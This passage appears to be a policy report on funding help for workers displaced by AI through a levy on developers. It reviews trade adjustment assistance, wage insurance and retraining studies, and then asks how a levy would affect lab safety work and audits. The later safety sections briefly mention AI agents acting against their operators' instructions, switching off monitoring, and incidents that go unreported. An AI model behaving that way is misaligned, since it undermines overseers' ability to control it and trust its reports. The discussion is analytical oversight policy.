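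Over the next six years the government received 26 applications and approved none. Workers had to show that a trade agreement had increased imports and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss, and the commission judging applications read these rules very strictly. Union members began to call the programme "burial insurance".

Congress loosened the rules in 1974 and gave officials 60 days to decide each case. The government approved 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. President Reagan then persuaded Congress to cut the payments, and his officials became much stricter. The approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in the next two years, although the law's basic purpose had not changed. The programme later expanded to cover workers whose plants moved to Mexico or Canada, workers at suppliers of firms hurt by imports,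 and, from 2009, service workers.

The 1974 law also created a trust fund that was supposed to grow with imports, much as Casar's fund would grow with AI sales, but the government never put it into operation. TAA instead depended on Congress to renew it, usually as part of a bargain over a trade agreement. Congress reached no such bargain in 2022, and the Department of Labor stopped accepting new applications on 1 July. By September 2023 only 3,110 people were still receiving help, according to the department's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025).

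In March 2026, Representative Linda Sánchez, a California Democrat, introduced the *TAA Modernization Act* (2026) to revive the programme. The bill would also cover public employees whose jobs a state or local government outsources to a foreign company. Independent Media Institute's *Why Congress Needs to Bring Back Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2026), which supports the bill, reports that it has co-sponsors but predicts that it will struggle. Like the AI tax bills, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

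### How workers qualified, and how many did

A group of displaced workers or their representative had to petition the Department of Labor. An investigator then looked for one of three causes: imports had reduced the plant's sales, the company had moved production abroad, or the plant was a supplier or customer of another affected firm. An approval covered everyone laid off from the plant during a set period. The investigator could demand confidential company records, but still needed a lot of judgement to separate the effects of trade from those of automation.

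Approved workers could get free training, and unemployment payments for up to three years if they stayed in training. They also received a tax credit that covered most of their health insurance premiums. The Century Foundation, a think tank, puts TAA's average spending on training at $13,623 per participant, compared with $2,861 in the general federal programme for laid-off workers. In 2021 TAA spent $441 million on 21,286 participants, or about $20,700 each. At that cost, the $4.5 billion that a 3 per cent levy on AI developers might raise would support about 217,000 people.

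Most workers who needed Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) never used it. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, including those displaced by imports from other countries, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

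A 2013 study by the same three economists compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. Places whose industries competed more with Chinese imports lost more manufacturing jobs, and government payments to their residents rose. Most of the extra money came through medical, retirement and disability programmes, and hardly any through TAA. The public was already paying for the losses from trade, but mostly through programmes that do little to help people back to work.

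Equitable Growth blames low participation in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) partly on officials' focus on excluding ineligible workers. Applicants often waited months or years after losing their jobs to get any help. Even at approved plants, only about half of workers used any of TAA's services.

The European Union set up the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund in 2006 for workers displaced by trade. Since 2021 the fund has covered workers displaced by any large restructuring, including one caused by automation. A government can usually apply when a company lays off at least 200 people within four months. The fund then pays most of the cost of retraining, help with finding work, and grants for starting a business, but it does not cover ordinary unemployment benefits.

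This rule avoids arguments about what caused a layoff but leaves out small layoffs, such as the insurer's 20 claims handlers. The fund is also tiny. The EU's 2021–2027 budget originally capped it at €186 million a year, about 40 cents per resident. Reports on the fund mostly count how many participants found work, without a comparison group, so they can't show how many would have found work anyway.

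### Why one study found losses and another found gains

The best-known evaluation of TAA is *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), which the research firm Mathematica and a partner produced for the Department of Labor. The study followed people in 26 randomly chosen states who had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. It matched each participant with similar people from the same area who had worked in manufacturing and claimed unemployment insurance but could not use TAA.

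| Outcome | TAA participants | Matched comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Received training | 66% | 27% |
| Average time in education and training | 49 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Earned a qualification within four years | 51% | 21% |
| Weeks worked in the fourth year | 33 | 35 |

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) got displaced workers into training, but an evaluation found that in the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group. Only 37 per cent of those who had trained for a particular occupation were working in it. The share was above half for people who trained as health-care practitioners or drivers, and about a third for those who trained for office work. The evaluation estimated that the programme's costs to society exceeded its benefits by $53,802 per participant. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* used the study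 to argue that Congress should let TAA expire.

The result depends heavily on the comparison group. People are more likely to enter a long training programme if they expect trouble finding a job, and matching on age, schooling and past pay can't fully account for that expectation. When Schochet and colleagues compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment insurance, participants were more likely to have jobs by the end of the four years and earned about the same. That comparison probably makes TAA look more effective than it was, because everyone who had used up their insurance had already gone months without finding work. The true effect may lie between the two estimates.

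Trainees also had bad timing. Many finished their courses and started looking for work during the recession that began in December 2007, whereas much of the comparison group had found jobs before it started.

Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci's evaluation found no evidence that Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) as a whole helped its beneficiaries find work. But beneficiaries who trained were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to have a job than those who didn't, and their loss of earnings was 8 to 10 points smaller. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of person who chooses to train.

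Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided this problem by comparing workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with workers whose petitions went to much stricter ones. Plants were assigned to investigators almost at random, so the two groups should be alike on average. Suppose a lenient investigator approves 70 per cent of petitions and a strict one approves 50 per cent. If workers with the lenient investigator earn an average of $10,000 more over ten years, the difference has to come from the extra 20 in every 100 who were approved. The programme would then have raised the earnings of those 20 by an average of $50,000 each.

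Hyman estimated from 20 years of census data that workers in the programme earned about $50,000 more over ten years than comparable workers outside it, even though they gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while they trained. They were also more likely to change industry and to move to places with better job prospects. The estimate applies best to borderline cases, where investigators might disagree about whether to approve a plant, and less well to plants that any investigator would have approved.

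The two studies probably conflict more because of the choice of comparison group and the recession than because of how long they followed people. The matched study may have compared people with poor prospects to people with better ones, at a time when late starters were especially unlucky. Schochet and colleagues stopped after four years, but Hyman found the largest gains soon after training, so following people for longer would not by itself turn a loss in the fourth year into a gain.

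The gains Hyman found shrank over the ten years, but only in states where training was short. A short course may teach skills for one job, which lose their value when that job changes, while a longer one may lead to a qualification that many employers recognise. Workers without training may also have slowly caught up.

Kennedy wanted TAA to protect support for free trade as well as help workers, and it may have partly achieved the first aim. Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 election voters punished the governing party more for job losses caused by foreign competition than for other job losses, especially where the government had refused more TAA applications. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that counties with higher TAA approval rates gave Donald Trump a slightly smaller share of the vote in 2016. A programme that worked might similarly protect political support for AI, which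 would give developers a selfish reason to help pay for it.

### Paying people to take a lower-paid job

Most of displaced workers' losses come from lower pay in their next job, according to *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in 2005. Unemployment insurance does not cover this loss, because it stops when the person starts work.

TAA offered workers aged 50 or over wage insurance as an alternative to retraining. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. A claims handler who went from $60,000 a year to $44,000 would receive $8,000 a year and reach the maximum after 15 months. A handler who found a job at $52,000 would get nothing, because the programme excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000.

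*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used the programme's minimum age of 50 to measure the effect of wage insurance on employment. People who lose their jobs just before and just after turning 50 are very similar, so a sudden jump in employment at 50 suggests that wage insurance caused it. But disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. The paper therefore made the same comparison among workers at plants that had been refused TAA, who faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance.

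Two years after the job losses, workers from approved plants who were just above the age limit had an employment rate 8.8 percentage points higher than those just below it. Among workers from refused plants, the rate was 7.7 points lower for those just above the limit. The 16.5-point difference between these two gaps is the estimated effect of eligibility for wage insurance.

Eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect disappeared by the end of the fourth. Over the four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more than those just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. The difference does not include the insurance payments. About two-thirds of it came from eligible workers being employed more of the time. They returned to work about three months sooner, and there was no clear sign that they accepted lower-paid jobs to do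 so.

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) more than paid for itself. By the economists' most likely estimate, payments and administration cost the government about $3,100 per eligible worker, while it gained $10,818, a little over half from lower spending on unemployment benefits and the rest from extra tax. People displaced by AI would normally qualify for only 26 weeks of unemployment insurance, far less than TAA offered, so the government would save less by getting them back to work early. But if their earnings rose as much as those of workers eligible for TAA, the extra tax alone would still cover the cost.

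*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggested that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects. Wage insurance paid the average recipient about $5,600, less than half of what TAA spent on training per participant. Even if all 142,393 people whose job cuts employers blamed on AI in 2026 received the full $10,000, the cost would be $1.4 billion, or just under 1 per cent of the leading developers' revenue.

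However, the estimates come from a very small programme. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of people making new claims for unemployment insurance were eligible, and employers didn't know who was eligible. If every displaced worker had wage insurance, employers could offer lower wages and let the government make up part of the difference. Eligible workers might also take jobs that other unemployed people would have got, in which case the gains to participants would overstate the benefit to the economy.

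Eligibility rules also affect how well these subsidies work. A trial in five Canadian cities offered an even larger subsidy, 75 per cent of the lost pay, but had only modest effects, partly because people had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. A German scheme required workers to apply before they started the new job, and few did. The permanent American version had neither rule, and more than 30 per cent of the eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks to do so.

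### Training for a particular industry

Randomised trials are the most reliable way to test training, because a lottery decides who is offered it. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) describes a national trial of the general federal training programme. One-on-one counselling raised employment and earnings, but access to training had no positive effect within 30 months.

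Programmes built around one industry have done much better. They typically screen applicants for basic skills and motivation, train those accepted for a field in which local employers are hiring, such as health care or computer support, and then help them find a job. Lawrence Katz and three co-authors reviewed several randomised trials of such programmes and found that they raised participants' earnings by more than 10 per cent, and in some cases by more than 30 per cent.

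It is unclear how far this success would carry over to displaced claims handlers. The trials mostly involved low-wage workers, many of whom had never had a good job, whereas a handler has a $60,000 salary to replace. The results also come from people whom the programmes had screened and considered likely to succeed. Jacobs points out that industry training may change who gets the good jobs without increasing their number. If 50 employers each have one vacancy and 500 people train for those vacancies, at least 450 of them will not get one.

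### Retraining people whose jobs AI can do

Only a few studies look at workers whose jobs AI might do. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses records from the main federal training programme between 2012 and 2023. It matches trainees from about 108,000 periods of training with similar people who had received only help looking for a job. The trainees most exposed to AI had often been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks.

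After the programme, trainees from jobs with high AI exposure earned about $1,470 more per quarter than matched workers, a gain of roughly 14 per cent. Trainees from less exposed jobs gained about a third more. Workers from highly exposed jobs who trained for another highly exposed job gained only $1,040. The economists conclude that most exposed workers do better by moving away from AI than by trying to work with it, though they estimate that in 25 to 40 per cent of occupations, workers who leave can earn more in jobs that are more exposed.

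These gains are larger than most earlier studies of training would suggest, and there are reasons for caution. The records cover only the first three quarters after the programme, so it is unclear whether the gains later faded, as they did for some TAA trainees. Caseworkers decide who can train and may choose people who would have done well anyway. Most of the gains also came from the most recent years, when employers were short of staff.

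In a later version of the paper, with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for exposed workers had risen from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 between 2022 and 2024. It rose mainly because more of these workers were moving into occupations less exposed to AI.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) is much less encouraging. Jacobs is affiliated with Google DeepMind, a company that a developer levy would cover. The study uses 23 million records from the same federal programme to examine whether people moved into less routine work, which older kinds of automation are less likely to replace. Among those with usable job records, 45 per cent returned to the same industry and 27 per cent to the same occupation.

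Fewer than 5 per cent of the people in these records received formal training. Most got only services such as job matching and career advice. The trainees did better than the rest. More than three-quarters of them earned more afterwards, but only 39 per cent moved to jobs with fewer routine mental tasks, and 29 per cent to jobs with fewer routine manual ones. Apprenticeships had the best results of any kind of training but made up just 2 per cent of the programme's training in 2023–24.

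The training may have caused little of the rise in pay. People often sign up when their earnings are unusually low, so their pay would tend to recover without it. Someone who normally earns $8,000 a quarter, drops to $3,000 after a layoff and then returns to $8,000 appears to have gained $5,000. The study also leaves out people who found no job afterwards, which makes the programme look better than it was.

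The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different risks. A job with few routine tasks, such as drafting contracts, can still be one that a language model could do. Jacobs and Canedy warn that a worker counted as a success in their study might have moved closer to the work AI does best.

### When AI takes the next job as well

Imports put whole industries out of business, but a textile worker who retrained as a nurse did not face Chinese competition for nursing jobs. AI is different because the same models keep getting better at new kinds of work. Suppose a claims handler gives up $10,000 in pay to retrain and then earns $6,000 a year more as a result, breaking even after 20 months. If AI takes over the new job after one year, the handler is $4,000 worse off and has to start again.

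Choosing a safe occupation is the hardest part of retraining for AI. The main measure of exposure in the study by Hyman and colleagues comes from people's ratings in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. It describes the past reasonably well, but a careers adviser in 2026 needs to know what AI will be able to do in 2030. The most common job among people leaving federal training was heavy truck driving, at 16 per cent. Language models can't do that job, but several companies are developing self-driving trucks. Nursing, also among the top destinations, looks safer because much of the work is physical and personal.

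Wage insurance does not require anyone to make this forecast. Displaced workers take whatever job they can find and still receive the payment. It would also suit people who lose several jobs in a row, if Congress allowed repeat claims and measured the loss from the first salary. If the loss were measured from the most recent salary instead, someone who fell from $60,000 to $44,000 and then to $36,000 would get help with only the last $8,000 after the second layoff. But a payment that ends after two years can't make up for a permanent fall in what employers will pay for human work.

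The state of the labour market matters for training too. If trainees did well in recent years because employers were short of staff, future trainees would do worse after AI displaced many people at once. The evidence on this is mixed, since a review by David Card and colleagues of more than 200 evaluations suggested that job programmes work better when unemployment is high. None of those evaluations covers a period when technology was replacing many office workers.

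AI would also displace a different group of people. According to the Progressive Policy Institute, the typical TAA participant was 51, three-quarters of participants came from manufacturing, and only 19 per cent had a college degree. Many workers in jobs exposed to AI are better placed to cope with losing them. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimates that 23.9 million of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs have an above-average ability to change jobs. Another 3.3 million are highly exposed and poorly placed to change jobs.

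Younger workers may also get more from training. In the Mathematica study, younger participants had caught up with their comparison group by the third year, while older participants were still behind at the end of the fourth. This is encouraging for a 25-year-old programmer who loses a job to AI, but TAA's rules would have excluded a graduate still looking for a first job.

The clearest lesson from TAA is to make help quick and easy to get. The Century Foundation has proposed extending TAA to people displaced by technology, using a list of affected occupations kept by the Department of Labor. If claims handlers were on the list, they could show they qualified much more easily than steelworkers could in the 1960s, though the department would have to update the list as fast as AI improved. Equitable Growth would offer most of the help to everyone who is laid off, which would largely remove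 the need for a list.

Training and wage insurance help displaced workers only if they are hired again. If AI replaced people faster than new jobs appeared, most of the money would have to go to income support. A year of income support for a claims handler costs $45,000 at the 75 per cent rate, four and a half times TAA's permanent $10,000 limit on wage insurance.

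## Whether a levy would make AI labs more careful

AI labs, the companies that would pay a developer levy, also decide how thoroughly to test their models before release. Their safety work aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, such as by helping criminals or acting against their operators' instructions. A levy could take money from that work, or it could slow the race between developers and so reduce the pressure to skip tests.

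Nobody has measured either effect, because no levy aimed at AI has run long enough to study. Even Virginia's tax on data-centre electricity began only in July 2026. The evidence comes from economic models and other industries.

| What a levy might do | Effect on safety | When the effect would be large |
|---|---|---|
| Make bigger models more expensive to build | Better or worse | The tax falls on computing at a high rate |
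| Take money that could pay for safety work | Worse | Developers struggle to raise money elsewhere |
| Shrink the reward for winning the race | Better or worse | The tax takes much of the winner's revenue |
| Move customers to less careful developers | Worse | Untaxed models are nearly as good |
| Pay for public oversight | Better | Inspectors have expertise and the power to act |

### A race in which computing buys both power and safety

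*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of computing affects safety. In the model, developers compete for one prize. Each buys computing and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. If two developers reach performance levels of 60 and 40, their chances of winning are 60 and 40 per cent. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize, and every developer may suffer a further loss.

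Two equations describe what the computing buys:

performance: p = B × Xp^β

safety: s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Xp and Xs are the amounts of computing used for performance and safety. A and B are constants, and β and α measure how quickly each kind of work improves with more computing. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder a model is to make safe as it becomes more capable. The result, s, is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 3 means three to one, or a 75 per cent chance.

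When developers are identical, more expensive computing makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is greater than α/β and less likely if θ is smaller. Higher prices lead developers to do less safety work, which raises the risk, but also to build weaker models, which lowers it.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing for research and uses 6 of them for safety. That is roughly Anthropic's split for one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Let α and β both be 0.5, which makes the threshold for θ equal to 1. Let the odds of avoiding disaster start at three to one.

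Now suppose higher prices halve both kinds of work. Halving the safety work multiplies the odds of safety by 0.71, and performance also falls to 0.71 of its old level. If θ is 2, the weaker model doubles the odds, so overall they rise to 4.24 to one, an 81 per cent chance of safety. If θ is 0.5, the weaker model raises the odds by only 19 per cent, and the chance of safety falls to 72 per cent.

| Change in computing | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
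|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3% less for both kinds of work | 74.9% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| Half as much for both kinds of work | 71.6% | 75.0% | 80.9% |
| 3 of the 6 safety units cut, performance unchanged | 68.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |

These figures assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Except in the last row, they also assume that developers don't change how they divide their computing power. In the full model, developers do change it, which makes the effects smaller but doesn't reverse them.

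A small tax hardly changes the chance of a safe outcome if developers cut everything in proportion, but it has a much larger effect if they take the whole cut from safety. In that case, losing 3 units out of 100 lowers the chance by 7 percentage points, whatever θ is.

A tax on revenue has a similar effect because it reduces the prize. If developers have nothing to lose in a disaster except the prize, taking 3 per cent of it is equivalent to raising the price of computing by 3.1 per cent. The Windfall Clause, under which a company promises to donate part of any enormous profit, would reduce the prize far more. A tax on profit that let developers deduct all their computing, and refunded losses, would change nothing in this version of the model, because it would reduce the prize and the cost of competing by the same proportion.

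Nobody knows the value of θ for today's models. Jensen and colleagues cite an early study in which language models trained to be harmless improved with size about as much as models trained to be helpful. This is some reason to think safety can keep pace with capability, but the study's chatbots, which date from 2022, are a poor guide to AI agents that can work for days without supervision.

In the model, the effect of a levy also depends on who escapes it. If one developer is ahead and capable AI systems are much harder to make safe, cheaper computing does more harm when it goes to the developer that is behind than when it goes to the leader, because a close rival gives the leader more reason to cut corners. An American levy that foreign developers didn't pay could likewise narrow an American lead.

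The model leaves out a lot. In it, developers can't join or leave the race, and reaching a capability sooner is valuable only for beating rivals. The economists tested their conclusions by computer for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them in general.

### What companies cut when money is short

Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are mostly accidents that never happen. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) examined whether American companies have more workplace injuries when they have less cash. They used injury records from 2002 to 2009 and three events that changed some companies' cash flow: a 2004 tax holiday for profits earned abroad, the financial crisis, and large swings in the price of oil. For each event, they compared workplaces owned by affected companies with similar workplaces owned by other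 companies.

In all three comparisons, injuries fell by 8.4 to 11.9 per cent for each one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow, an amount equal to 14.6 per cent of a company's assets. The tax holiday provides the best evidence, because injury rates in the two groups had followed almost the same path beforehand. In the financial crisis comparison, the groups had followed different paths, and the oil comparison included only 19 affected companies.

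If a company's revenue equals its assets and it absorbs a 3 per cent levy on revenue without raising prices, it loses cash worth 3 per cent of its assets. By these estimates, that would lead to about 2 per cent more injuries.

*Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) finds a much larger effect from taxes, using 13 increases and 20 cuts in US states' corporate tax rates. After an increase, injuries rose by 6 per cent compared with workplaces in states that did not change their taxes, and by 9.4 per cent compared with those just across the state border. Tax cuts had no similar effect. The rise in injuries was largest at companies with a weak safety culture and at those that only just met analysts' profit forecasts.

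A shortage of cash does not easily explain the size of this effect. The average tax increase was 0.8 percentage points. A company with profits equal to 10 per cent of its assets would have paid extra tax worth 0.08 per cent of its assets. Based on the estimates by Cohn and Wardlaw, that would lead to about 0.05 per cent more injuries, less than a hundredth of the increase found in the tax study. Managers may have cut back on safety to protect their reported profits, or injuries may have risen because of something else that changed in those states.

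A tax on sales also reduces the reward for rushing. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, separated this effect from the effect of a cash shortage by studying American metal mines. When world metal prices rose, mines had more cash for safety but also more to gain from digging faster, and injuries and safety violations rose substantially. When mines received extra cash without a higher price for their metal, injuries fell.

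A percentage levy lowers what a developer keeps from each sale, much as a fall in the metal price lowers what a mine earns. The mining results suggest that such a levy could make developers more careful overall, even though it leaves them with less cash. A fixed annual fee would be worse for safety because it would take the cash without making an extra sale less profitable.

Unlike accidents in mines and factories, AI accidents may mostly hurt outsiders rather than a company's own employees. Workplace injuries cost a company money, about $99,000 each by one of Cohn and Wardlaw's estimates, so AI developers may have less reason than mines and factories to protect safety spending. But developers can raise enormous sums from investors. Anthropic is heading for a stock-market value of up to $2 trillion, so it could probably still afford safety work after paying a 3 per cent levy. A levy is more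 likely to reduce safety spending at a developer that depends on new investment to cover its losses, or at one trying to meet a profit forecast.

### Slowing a dangerous technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how fast society should adopt a technology that raises productivity in many industries but may cause serious harm. They found that adoption should be gradual, because society learns about the danger over time. Firms adopt the technology too quickly when other people bear part of the harm. A tax at the same rate in every industry helps but usually isn't enough, because the danger differs between industries. For example, an AI model that sorts insurance claims and one that designs viruses would need different tax rates.

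Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), weighs faster growth against the risk of human extinction. In one example, AI raises living standards by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent annual chance of extinction. If people value extra income fairly highly even when they are rich, they should use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. The right amount of delay therefore depends heavily on people's preferences and on a risk that nobody can measure well. A levy set to cover displaced workers' costs would produce that amount of delay only by chance.

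### Why a flat levy does not reward care

A tax on all of a developer's output can reduce how much AI it sells, but it gives the developer little reason to make each model safer. Suppose a new model will bring in $10 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Tests costing $200 million would halve that chance and so reduce the expected harm by $500 million. Under a 3 per cent levy, the developer owes $300 million whether or not it runs the tests, so it saves $200 million by skipping them.

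If the developer were liable for all the harm, the tests would save it an expected $500 million. But if it could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt, the tests would save it an expected $100 million, and it would again skip them.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, whose model of robot taxes supports a small temporary rate, found that requiring tests or official approval isn't enough on its own to solve this problem. When testing is cheap, combining compulsory tests with liability comes close to the best outcome, even if developers can't pay for all the harm they cause.

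Casar's levy has the same weakness as the flat levy in the example. Its rate rises with unemployment, which a developer can't reduce by testing its models more carefully. Sanders's plan would instead give the public seats on company boards, where directors could vote for more testing.

Congress could make the levy depend on each developer's conduct. Suppose two developers each have $50 billion in revenue, and the law charges 2 per cent to a developer that passes a safety audit and 4 per cent to one that fails. Passing would save a developer $1 billion a year, enough to pay for a lot of safety work. But the levy would raise $3 billion if only one developer passed and $2 billion if both did. Displaced workers would lose a third of the money because the AI companies had become more careful. To avoid this, Congress could guarantee the workers' fund a fixed amount and set the average rate to raise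 it.

Models of technology races give some support to this approach. Jensen and colleagues cite Han and co-authors (2021), who found that taxing unsafe development and subsidising safe development can both reduce risk, though taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation. But in Jensen and colleagues' own model, subsidising computing for a developer that is only slightly more safety-conscious than its rival often makes disaster more likely, because the rival cuts corners to keep up. That subsidy doesn't require the developer to do anything in return, so a discount for passing an audit might work better.

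### Insurance premiums that rise with injuries

Many employers already pay a charge that depends on their safety record. Workers' compensation insurance pays people who get hurt at work, and many systems use experience rating, which raises an employer's premium if its workers make more claims than the industry average.

Research in California suggests that experience rating reduces claims. WCIRB, the state's workers' compensation rating bureau, compared employers newly subject to experience rating with unrated employers of similar size in the same industries. Three years after the first rating, claims had fallen by 17 per cent relative to the unrated group. Neuhauser (2012) estimated that extending experience rating to smaller employers would cut their injuries and costs by 8 to 16 per cent. The incentive can be strong for a small firm. In one of his examples, a single $3,700 claim adds $12,000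 to an employer's premiums over three years.

The Canadian evidence is weaker. *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs* (Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason, 2006) studied a modest form of experience rating that British Columbia introduced in 1986. Claims for short-term disability and for medical care alone became less common, but the costs of most types of claim did not change. A study of Ontario suggested that experience rating may even harm prevention by leading employers to focus more on what happens after an injury, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Premiums may encourage employers to focus on post-injury events, not prevention*.

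Employers can also reduce claims by discouraging injured workers from filing them. The Institute for Work and Health's *Experience rating* mentions a British Columbia study that found that many injured workers did not file claims. Neuhauser says the effect he estimated comes from better safety, not less reporting. An AI developer might be able to hide incidents more easily than an employer can hide injuries, because a misbehaving AI agent can't file a claim and outsiders may never see the records. A tax on reported incidents could therefore leave regulators knowing less. Congress could reduce this risk by charging more for concealing an incident than for reporting one.

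Serious AI accidents are also too rare to show which developers are careful. Suppose a careful developer has a 1-in-50 chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 1-in-20 chance. After five years, the careful one has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record and the careless one a 77 per cent chance, so a levy rate based only on accidents would often reward careless developers for being lucky.

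The effect of a levy would also depend on how quickly its rate can change. Emile Tompa of the Institute for Work and Health points out that one very good year makes little difference to an employer's premium in British Columbia, so an employer has to stay safe for many years to earn a large discount. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from behaving well for one audit and then relaxing. But it would also delay the reward, which might make it less persuasive to a company worried about what a rival will do next month.

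### What auditors could check

Audits would give regulators more information than accident records if auditors could measure something that matters for safety, perhaps how a developer divides its computing. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log every job that runs on its chips, including the hours used and the purpose. Auditors would check the logs, and the company would publish the totals. A government could then charge a lower rate to developers that devote more computing to safety.

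The proposal is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, for which small errors might not matter. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that error applied to all research computing, it would be as large as the share Anthropic says it devotes to safety, so a company could double its reported safety work without doing any more of it.

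Defining safety work is also difficult. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to control but also more useful to customers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest counting doubtful cases as work that makes AI more capable, so that companies can't escape limits by renaming projects. They would even consider dropping the exemption for some safety work if that work proved too hard to judge. In a tax, these rules would prevent cheating but charge developers the full rate for some real safety research.

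Auditors also need access that a company can't withdraw. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and capabilities in 2026. METR never finished the check because Anthropic changed its scope partway through, according to 杨's (2026) article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *Anthropic承认限制直接加速AI开发的能力*. A tax law could give auditors a legal right to the records, which they don't have in a voluntary evaluation.

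How a lab divides its computing between safety and other work is weak evidence of whether the safety work is any good. An auditor could instead check for particular measures, such as outside testing before release or monitoring that an AI agent can't switch off. Those checks relate more directly to preventing harm, but companies may learn to satisfy the checklist without making their models safer.

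### Taxing computing when algorithms improve

Computing is attractive as a tax base because chips are hard to hide. Anthropic has called computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). But the link between computing and dangerous capabilities may be weakening. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better methods of building and training models, known as algorithmic progress, have dominated recent growth in capabilities.

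Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some of the most capable in the industry, used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. California's AI safety law uses that number as its threshold for frontier models. A tax that applied only above the same threshold would miss those models. In June 2026 Anthropic recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25.

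Such a tax would also add little to the cost of the models it did cover. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 10^26 calculations cost about $140 million. A 3 per cent tax would add $4.2 million, a trivial amount for a company that spent $5.6 billion on computing in one quarter.

A tax on all computing would do more, because developers also need chips to discover better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress depends on both research labour and computing:

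speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

If a developer's budget stayed the same, a 3 per cent tax would reduce the computing it could buy by 2.9 per cent. Progress would slow by 1.3 per cent, so a year's worth of improvements would take about five days longer. With a 30 per cent tax, they would take about 46 days longer. Tadepalli concludes that the importance of computing in research favours rules that restrict computing, but these figures suggest that a low tax would restrict it very little.

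The effect could be larger if the best algorithms work only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a very large one four times as efficient. A developer that could afford only small runs would gain little from such a method and might not notice it. But Davidson thinks scale dependence is probably not a significant obstacle to rapid progress, given how AI companies are likely to measure their improvements.

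Kaplan's statement therefore weakens the case for taxing large training runs more than the case for taxing all computing, since Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But a tax on all computing would also make safety research and serving customers more expensive, and these may pose much less danger.

Some AI researchers would rather limit AI capabilities directly than tax developers. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers agree not to exceed certain capability levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would apply whether a developer reached that level through more chips or better algorithms, whereas a developer facing a tax could pay it and continue.

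### Paying for inspectors

A levy could also improve safety by funding people to check AI companies' work. Faivre and Cen argue that many plans for AI oversight depend on auditing and monitoring that governments can't afford, partly because private companies offer AI experts much higher pay. Employing 300 specialists at $300,000 each would cost $90 million a year, which is 2 per cent of the $4.5 billion that a 3 per cent levy might raise. Oversight would therefore take little money away from displaced workers.

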